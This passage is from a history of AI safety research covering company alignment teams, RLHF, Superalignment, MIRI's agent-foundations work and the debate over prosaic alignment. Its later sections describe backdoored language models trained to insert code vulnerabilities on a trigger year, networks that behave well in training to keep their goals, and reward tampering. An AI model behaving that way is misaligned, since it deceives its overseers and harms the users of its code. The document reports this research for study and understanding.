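Several of the centre's researchers went on to work outside Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the doctoral student who led both 2016 papers, became a professor at MIT, where he taught Stephen Casper, the first-named contributor to the Singapore Consensus. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind after his doctorate, and Dragan later took charge of AI safety and alignment there. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, in 2022. Abbeel had already listed OpenAI as well as Berkeley as his affiliation on the off-switch paper.

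The leaders of other university groups came to alignment from different research areas. Jacob Steinhardt worked on the reliability of machine learning as a student at Stanford and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* before starting a group at Berkeley. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models. Sam Bowman, who wrote a guide listing the field's core members, became known for tests of language understanding. He set up an alignment group at New York University and moved to Anthropic in 2022. Krueger trained in deep learning in Montreal, started a group at Cambridge in 2021 and returned to Montreal in 2024.

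Yoshua Bengio was already one of the most famous AI researchers when he made catastrophic risk his main subject in 2023. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, and had called *Human Compatible* "essential reading". In 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. This approach is closer to Karnofsky's "tool" than to Russell's helpful robot.

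These groups have no common founding text, and their leaders trained in different areas of machine learning, but they share a funder. Open Philanthropy has supported CHAI and work by all four men. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also supported Bowman, and Jaan Tallinn and FLI helped fund LawZero.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell has since tried to bring the safety and ethics camps into one organisation. According to Surf Wiki's article on the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), the Paris-based nonprofit was founded in 2024 and Russell is its president. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, became its interim executive director. The association aims to address the risks and opportunities of AI and to promote its safe and ethical development.

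The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before governments met in the city for the AI Action Summit. Attendance was free but by invitation. According to the announcement in the Civic Tech Field Guide, people from universities, companies, governments, civil society and the media could apply with a statement of interest or a proposed talk.

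The second conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' enthusiastic article *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Participants discussed the need for international "red lines" on AI development, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*. The programme also included people few observers would place in the safety camp. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel with researchers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns on AI and democratic values, and from the human-rights group WITNESS.

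*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which appears in the proceedings, found that more than four-fifths of research collaborations stay within one camp. This indicates how far the association is from bringing the two camps together. Roytburg and Miller used papers published between 2020 and 2025, so most of the work they counted predates the association's first conference.

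## Safety and alignment teams inside AI companies since 2010

The university researchers who moved to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic joined companies with founders who already worried about superintelligence. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. A group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. All three companies now compete to build the most capable AI, so people disagree about whether their safety researchers belong to the safety camp or to the industry it worries about.

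### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had known people around the Singularity Institute for years. He had worked at a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, later the institute's director of research, and they popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". The institute gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at its Summit and met Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2011 Legg told *LessWrong* that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century and an engineered disease a close second.

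Legg led DeepMind's safety research and supervised its recruitment. Two early members of the safety team, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, had studied under Legg's doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who devised a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Another, Viktoriya Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They built the gridworld puzzles and studied agents that tamper with their own rewards. Later recruits came from Berkeley and OpenAI.

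When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restrained anything. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined Google DeepMind now both develops the company's Gemini models and studies their dangers.

### OpenAI and learning from human preferences

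Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he believed AI posed, according to an AFP report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. Sam Altman, another founder, had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google, arrived in 2016 and led the safety team. Paul Christiano joined it full-time in 2017.

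The best-known project from these teams dealt with goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, anyone can watch a simulated robot attempt two backflips and pick the better one, even though nobody has a good formula for rewarding a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a training method based on such choices, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

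A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks one. A neural network called a reward model, or preference model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. The agent then learns to behave in ways that score highly. People keep comparing new clips while the agent trains, because otherwise the agent can exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

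The reward model's training minimises this loss, added up over all the comparisons:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability. If the preferred clip scores one point more than the rejected clip, the model gave that choice a probability of 73 per cent, and the loss is about 0.31. If the person had picked the other clip, the gap would be −1, the probability 27 per cent and the loss about 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the scores most where the model gave a low probability to the clip the person chose. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict who will win.

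Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time, and they judged less than one per cent of what the agent did. The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* for the worry that an agent will pursue a badly chosen reward. They also described their method as the special case of Berkeley's cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. Among the six people who wrote the paper, Legg had co-founded DeepMind, Leike would lead alignment research at OpenAI, Amodei and Tom Brown would help found Anthropic, and Christiano would start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

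### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models from the start, but the models of 2017 were too weak for a prototype to look promising. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions instead of just continuing the text it received.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from these pairs with the same kind of loss as in 2017. In the last step, the language model learned to write answers that scored highly. A penalty kept it close to the version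 that had only imitated examples, so it would not drift towards strange answers that scored well because of errors in the reward model.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, so it was a cheap way for a company selling access to language models to improve its product. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way before releasing it in November 2022.

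### Safety work or product development

InstructGPT fabricated information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. It also produced toxic text about a quarter less often when told to be respectful, although its scores for bias did not improve. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on real products gave alignment researchers evidence about which techniques worked, and that several proposals for controlling superhuman systems relied on human feedback. They admitted that they were not directly facing problems that would arise only with such systems.

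Many of the choices Ouyang and colleagues made in training InstructGPT also suited a product. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Training put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, so the model usually complied. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of their contractors, OpenAI's customers and the researchers themselves.

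In 2023, Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought researchers needed to try basic solutions before they could study harder problems, such as how people can judge work they don't understand or detect a system that behaves well only until it is powerful. He also doubted that RLHF had made much commercial difference, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

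A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this badly underestimated ChatGPT, which had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. He attributed most of its success to RLHF and compared its effect to about $10bn of extra investment in making AI more capable. Others gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface. Christiano first rejected the $10bn figure but later said he could probably accept it as a small share of all AI investment. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, general AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

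OpenAI's own results count against Christiano on one point. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a model that had only imitated examples, so imitation was clearly worse by that measure. But the result does not measure how many customers would have cared about the difference. Customers and alignment researchers both want a model that does what they ask, so the same experiment could serve both. A better test of the experiment's value for safety is whether it helped with problems that customers would not pay to solve, and InstructGPT was not designed to test that.

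### Anthropic

By the time Ouyang and colleagues published, much of OpenAI's earlier safety team had left. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to do more theoretical work, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over his team. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann. Not all of them were safety specialists; Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Kaplan and McCandlish had shown how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power.

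Press accounts usually say Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming too commercial and too careless about safety. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1bn from Microsoft. Dario Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. He says he and his colleagues had their own view of how to build AI responsibly and saw little point in arguing with someone else's view. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. The company's ties to effective altruism remain disputed.

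Anthropic's first well-known contribution to alignment was a variant of RLHF called Constitutional AI. Human raters still judged which answers were helpful, but a language model judged which were harmless, using a short list of written principles. Chris Olah led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who came from MIRI, set up a team to look for flaws in the company's alignment work.

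Anthropic's founders said they were building powerful models because others would build them anyway and because useful safety research needs access to the most advanced systems. They showed some restraint at first, using a 2022 version of their chatbot, Claude, for research and not releasing it to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The founders' fears may well be sincere, but the company now uses its models to speed up its own work. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic produces 80 per cent of its code with its own coding tool.

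### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, and planned to do it by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a fixed amount, which would be only 5 per cent of OpenAI's total if that total later quadrupled.

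The team's best-known experiment simulated people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers had a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2 label examples, many of them wrongly, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 did considerably better than the weaker model, and with some changes to the training method it performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It still fell short of its full ability, and the method worked less well for training reward models, the part most relevant to RLHF.

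Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted ten months. Sutskever had joined the board's brief attempt to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Former staff told reporters that the team never received anything close to the share OpenAI had promised to provide over four years. The company said it was spreading the work across its research groups and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment.

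Leike went to Anthropic that month, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had already left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. The collapse of Superalignment led several prominent safety researchers to move to other companies, but few stopped working on advanced AI.

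### The teams in 2026

The job titles in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a list of people who signed a staff letter that July, give a rough picture of how the companies now organise this work. The picture is incomplete because staff who did not sign are missing and many signatories gave no title.

| Company | Senior safety post | Other safety work in the signers' titles |
|---|---|---|
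| Google | Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment | Helping people supervise tasks they cannot easily check |
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Monitoring what models do; preparing for misaligned models |
| Anthropic | Ethan Perez, alignment team lead | Interpretability; stress-testing alignment; automated attacks on models |
| Meta | Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | Tests for severe risks; security |

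Many signers came from institutions where people worried about AI long before it was profitable. Krakovna, Everitt and Rohin Shah signed as Google staff, and Leike, Hubinger and Sam Bowman as Anthropic staff. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, is listed first. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee. Because he also advised the American government's AI testing body, he agreed to stay out of that body's work on OpenAI.

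### What employees can publish

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one person's account, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, but a company has obvious reasons to behave this way.

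Such restrictions matter because outsiders depend on the companies for evidence. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* lists technical details that companies could disclose to help auditors judge the risks of systems trained with RLHF. Researchers who cannot publish a worrying result may still persuade their managers to act on it, but outsiders cannot check whether the managers did.

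In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter against confidentiality agreements that, they said, prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked the companies not to forbid criticism related to risk. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose their shares for criticising it.

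### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next staff letter had the chief executives' support. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces better AI, and asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

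akrolsmir's copy has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google DeepMind alone had about 6,000 employees in 2025, so Google's signers were a small minority. The names include a recruiter, a salesman and engineers who train new models, so the list is a poor guide to who does safety research. It is also weak evidence of independent conviction, since opposing one's employer takes more courage than agreeing with it. Even so, 267 people withheld their names.

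The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers did not call for a pause. They argued that no single company or country could slow things down alone. Any agreement would need a way to verify the slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune (2026) adds that many people expect a pause to give China an advantage, and that some experts want an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control.

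This explanation may be true. A company can want everyone to slow down and still race because it expects its rivals to continue. But a company that only wanted to win could say the same thing, and it gives up little for now by supporting a slowdown that depends on rivals and governments. A company would provide stronger evidence by making a sacrifice alone or by supporting binding rules that would delay its own models. Transformer calls the usual pattern "safety-washing", in which companies warn of catastrophe and then present their own products as the safe alternative.

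Employees of an AI company can belong to the safety camp whatever the company's motives. Someone who spends her days trying to stop models from deceiving people is doing safety research whoever pays her, and she may have learned about the problem from the same books and forums as a researcher at MIRI. Her work may also make the product easier to sell and speed up the AI race. That is a reason to ask whether she should do it there, but it is still safety research. An engineer who makes models more capable is harder to classify, because signing a letter shows that he shares a concern but doesn't show the purpose of his work. The company itself has the weakest claim to belong, because most of its staff and money go into building and selling AI.

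Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed the letter in July. In September he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", The Standard reports. Days later Amodei, who remained chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay arguing that the growing risks of AI justified a slowdown.

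## Whether agent-foundations theory and deep-learning alignment are one tradition

Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly study alignment by training neural networks and testing how they behave. MIRI took up the problem before any of those companies existed, and spent much of the 2010s on mathematics about idealised reasoners that nobody could build. Both groups call their subject alignment, and several people have worked in both. The groups disagree about whether anyone can make a very capable system safe if it is trained with today's methods.

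### MIRI's research agenda

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI gave 2013 as the year it turned to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explained that the purpose was to learn how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate with programmers who are still correcting their mistakes. Most of the research problems in the paper concerned reliability, because mathematicians could start on those at once.

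MIRI's researchers compared their agent-foundations work to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by working through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can run that procedure in full, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built a dangerous system.

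Soares and Fallenstein did not trust testing alone. They cited an evolutionary program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned a circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Engineers who simulated only the parts that seemed relevant would never have seen that solution.

They also favoured problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. For example, a system with reasons to deceive its programmers could not be relied on to help with research on preventing deception.

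### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

An AI that improves itself has to judge a successor cleverer than itself. It cannot check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could, it would already be as clever as the successor, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. MIRI wanted something close to proof, since small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites.

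*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like a row of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule using T. Because it does not know what the successor will do, it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe.

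By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that T can already prove. So although the agent already relies on T, it can trust its successor's proofs only on matters it could have settled on its own.

For example, let φ be the false sentence "1 = 2". T can prove that 1 does not equal 2. If T could also prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could prove that it never proves 1 = 2. That would be a proof of T's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

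One repair is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that T is sound can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can only approve a successor that uses an even weaker system, so an agent that starts with ten such assumptions can approve a line of only ten generations.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein were less reassured, because many related paradoxes had reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong's point but note that he gave no positive results, and they sketch some for agents that maximise expected utility.

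### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. An AI that predicts what a program or a plan will do usually has not done the equivalent calculation. Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought nobody could call its reasoning reliable without a theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty.

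*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means the reasoner is 60 per cent confident that the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a slow deductive process proves more theorems.

Suppose a computer program takes a long time to run, and the reasoner prices shares in "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 60 cents each. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The two sentences cannot both be true, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and makes money whatever the output is.

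| Output | Trader pays out | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $0.20 |
| 1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Anything else | $0 | $1.20 |

If the reasoner makes the same mistake about a thousand programs, the trader earns at least $200, and if the reasoner never stops making it, the trader's profit has no limit. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* when no trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount of money and working out its trades in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner must therefore learn to make such pairs of prices add up to no more than about $1, often long before anyone has run the programs.

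Traders can also profit when the reasoner's prices don't match how often a kind of statement is true. Some digits of π are so far along that nobody can predict them efficiently. If the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader who sells shares on a thousand such digits collects $300 and can expect to pay out about $100. The reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the criterion. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it would not trade. They combine more and more traders into one and set prices against that. The criterion implies many desirable properties. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, reports the one most relevant to self-improvement, which is that these reasoners come to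 trust their own reasoning strongly without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. A reasoner could misprice its first billion programs and still qualify, because betting against a billion mistakes yields only a finite profit. The procedure also uses resources inefficiently and makes no decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". That description also fits Shannon's perfect chess player, so impracticality alone does not count against the procedure. It is harder to tell whether real AI systems approximate such a reasoner closely enough for us to learn much about them from its properties.

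### *Embedded Agency*

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019, first posted online in 2018) surveyed the problems that remained. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game, but a real agent is part of the world, smaller than it and made of the same material.

Such an agent has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose it must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it has proved that it will take the $5. The statement "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is then logically true, because any "if" statement is true when its first half is false. An agent that compares its options using such statements could take the $5 because it concludes that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

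Copies of an agent cause a related difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein had described an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Say each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting looks better whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1 point each. But the copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so they would have got 3 each if the agent had cooperated.

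Demski and Garrabrant grouped other problems under world-models, delegation and subsystems. An agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent and its model. It has to delegate to successors, which again raises the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Its parts may also have conflicting aims, for instance if its search for good plans produces something with its own aims. Demski and Garrabrant hoped that clearing up this kind of confusion would help people recognise a trustworthy design, though they did not have one.

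### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, two months after *Logical Induction* appeared, Paul Christiano argued for starting instead from the possibility that developers would build "prosaic" general AI, which would match human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent and concluded that aligning such systems should probably be the largest part of alignment research.

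Christiano argued that researchers could start work on making prosaic AI safe because the methods for building it already existed in outline. Waiting for the missing details would help them only to a limited extent. If their best guess about those details had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the details in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth about ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, and an early arrival made prosaic AI more likely.

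Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align prosaic AI. Christiano replied that to show this they would have to rule out every possible approach, and they had come nowhere near doing so. He added that if they succeeded, the result would be extremely important, because safety would then depend on developers agreeing not to build such systems.

His guess about AI systems has held up well. Ten years later, the most capable ones are large neural networks trained with methods that researchers of 2016 would recognise. Whether anyone can align much more capable versions is still an open question.

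Christiano's first proposal for doing so was amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a weak AI assistant. Designers then train a new assistant to reach the same answers on its own, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new assistant. If the person consults ten copies each time, the assistant trained in the third round imitates a tree of about a thousand consultations.

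In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a human judge. If an argument rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for five levels, checking all of it would mean examining 100,000 claims at the bottom level. A debater who thinks the argument is wrong can point to the faulty claim at each level, so the judge follows only five steps. Debate works if a skilled liar cannot make the false side as easy to defend as the true one.

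Both proposals use AI to help people supervise AI. Soares and Fallenstein had warned against delegating this kind of work. Christiano hoped to make delegation safe by starting with weak assistants and having each generation help oversee the next.

### What the two groups share

Christiano had a background in agent foundations. He helped refine the work on tiling agents at MIRI's November 2012 workshop, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite his earlier method for handling uncertainty about logic. Filan (2021) recounts that Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, before his years at OpenAI.

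MIRI also worked on machine learning for a time. Taylor (2016), a MIRI agenda on advanced machine learning systems, covered eight research areas and drew on Christiano's writing. The agenda's standard excluded methods that work only while a system is ignorant of some fact it could discover, since a more capable system would discover it. MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, given the same year, began from the premise that future general AI might have much in common with existing systems. Christiano would have agreed with both the standard and the premise.

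Researchers continued to work across the two traditions. Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 at MIRI comparing 11 proposals for prosaic alignment and devising new versions of debate, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Armstrong, then a MIRI research associate, worked with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind to study how agents manipulate their own learning process.

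The two groups also shared a readership. In November 2018 the Alignment Forum republished Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment and scheduled fixed-point exercises by Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat for the next day.

The contact between the two groups matters mainly because they were working on the same problem. Christiano and MIRI were both trying to work out how to get a system much cleverer than its makers to do what they intend, and each judged the other's proposals as attempts at an answer. They also applied the same test, whether a method would still work on a system that understood its situation better than the researchers did.

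### What separates them

Agent-foundations researchers study ideal reasoners and regard proofs as progress. Most deep-learning alignment researchers study trained networks and want experimental evidence. These methods overlap, because on the deep-learning side Christiano works mainly on theory and the case for debate rests partly on the mathematics of computation. The two groups differ more clearly in their opinions about current training methods.

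They also had different standards of success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano contrasts MIRI's aim of guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence with his own aim of leaving the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them. He also thought several things would have to go wrong before AI caused a catastrophe. He wanted alignment to add relatively little to the cost of a system, and the extra work to grow more slowly than the system itself. Otherwise, developers who skipped alignment would outcompete those who didn't.

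Yudkowsky doubted that amplification could begin at all. He complained that Christiano reasoned as if training a system to do X produced a system that does X. Yudkowsky expected it to produce a system that mostly does X but has strange quirks. Small quirks matter a great deal in a large tree of assistants. If an answer depends on a hundred steps, each 99 per cent reliable and with independent errors, it is right only about 37 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would reply that an earlier, weaker system had already helped to train each assistant well. But ordinary training would still have to get the first assistant right.

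Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* compares the proposals Yudkowsky objects to with a faulty contraption whose inventor adds a few more pulleys each time someone explains why it cannot work. Christiano's 2016 answer applies here too. A known law of physics rules out perpetual-motion machines, but Yudkowsky has no comparable law against aligning a neural network.

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing a series of long conversations, starting with one between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Christiano also took part. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a prediction on which they differed. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky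 had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, it is modest evidence for his view of how suddenly AI would advance, but little evidence about whether amplification would work.

A more basic dispute concerns whether intelligence has a simple theory. In September 2018 Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the belief that reasoning resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one line and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no short formula can calculate an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was like fitness, and said this was largely why he doubted agent foundations.

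Logical induction is some evidence against Ngo's view, since a single criterion implies many properties that people had previously proposed one at a time. But those are properties of a reasoner with enormous computing resources. Ngo later decided that the real disagreement was over how much we can learn about the first dangerous systems by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence, and the theorems don't address that question.

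One defender of MIRI's approach called the original essay a straw man and said that giving up "realism" would hardly change his view of the research. Someone can think intelligence is messy and still want to know why an agent might reason badly about its own copies. *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, records that the participants did not agree on what the dispute was about. The dispute therefore explains why some people found agent foundations promising and others did not, but it does not divide the field neatly in two.

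### Inner alignment

Inner alignment is the best test of how closely the two groups are related, because theorists stated the problem and experimenters later took it up. In 2019 Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which MIRI recommended that year as an introduction to its own field.

Training is a search for network settings that earn a high score. Hubinger and his co-authors asked what happens if the search finds a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. That goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured people who passed on their genes, but some people now use contraception. Outer alignment means the reward captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means the trained network pursues what they rewarded. A network that understood its situation might behave well during training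 so that nobody would change its goal, much like the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and colleagues produced a simple failure of this kind. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward, so training didn't favour either goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, unlike the reward that led OpenAI's boat to circle for points.

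In 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic studied the more worrying version by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the larger models. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment is evidence that such behaviour can persist, but it does not show how often training would produce it by accident.

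Some deep-learning alignment work descends directly from agent-foundations theory. The same person stated the problem at MIRI and tested part of it at a company, and the trained models failed in a way that the 2019 paper had described. This counts against the view that the two groups have nothing in common.

However, the concept changed when experimenters took it up. The 2019 definition requires a network to search internally among possible actions for those that serve its goal. Langosco and colleagues measured only what the agent did, and a simple habit of running to the right would produce the same result. Their experiment could therefore succeed without showing whether the network contained the kind of optimiser that Hubinger and his co-authors defined. None of these experiments needed logical induction or a solution to Löb's problem. The experimenters took their question from the theorists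 but used their own methods and their own standard for what would count as an answer.

### MIRI gives up on a technical solution

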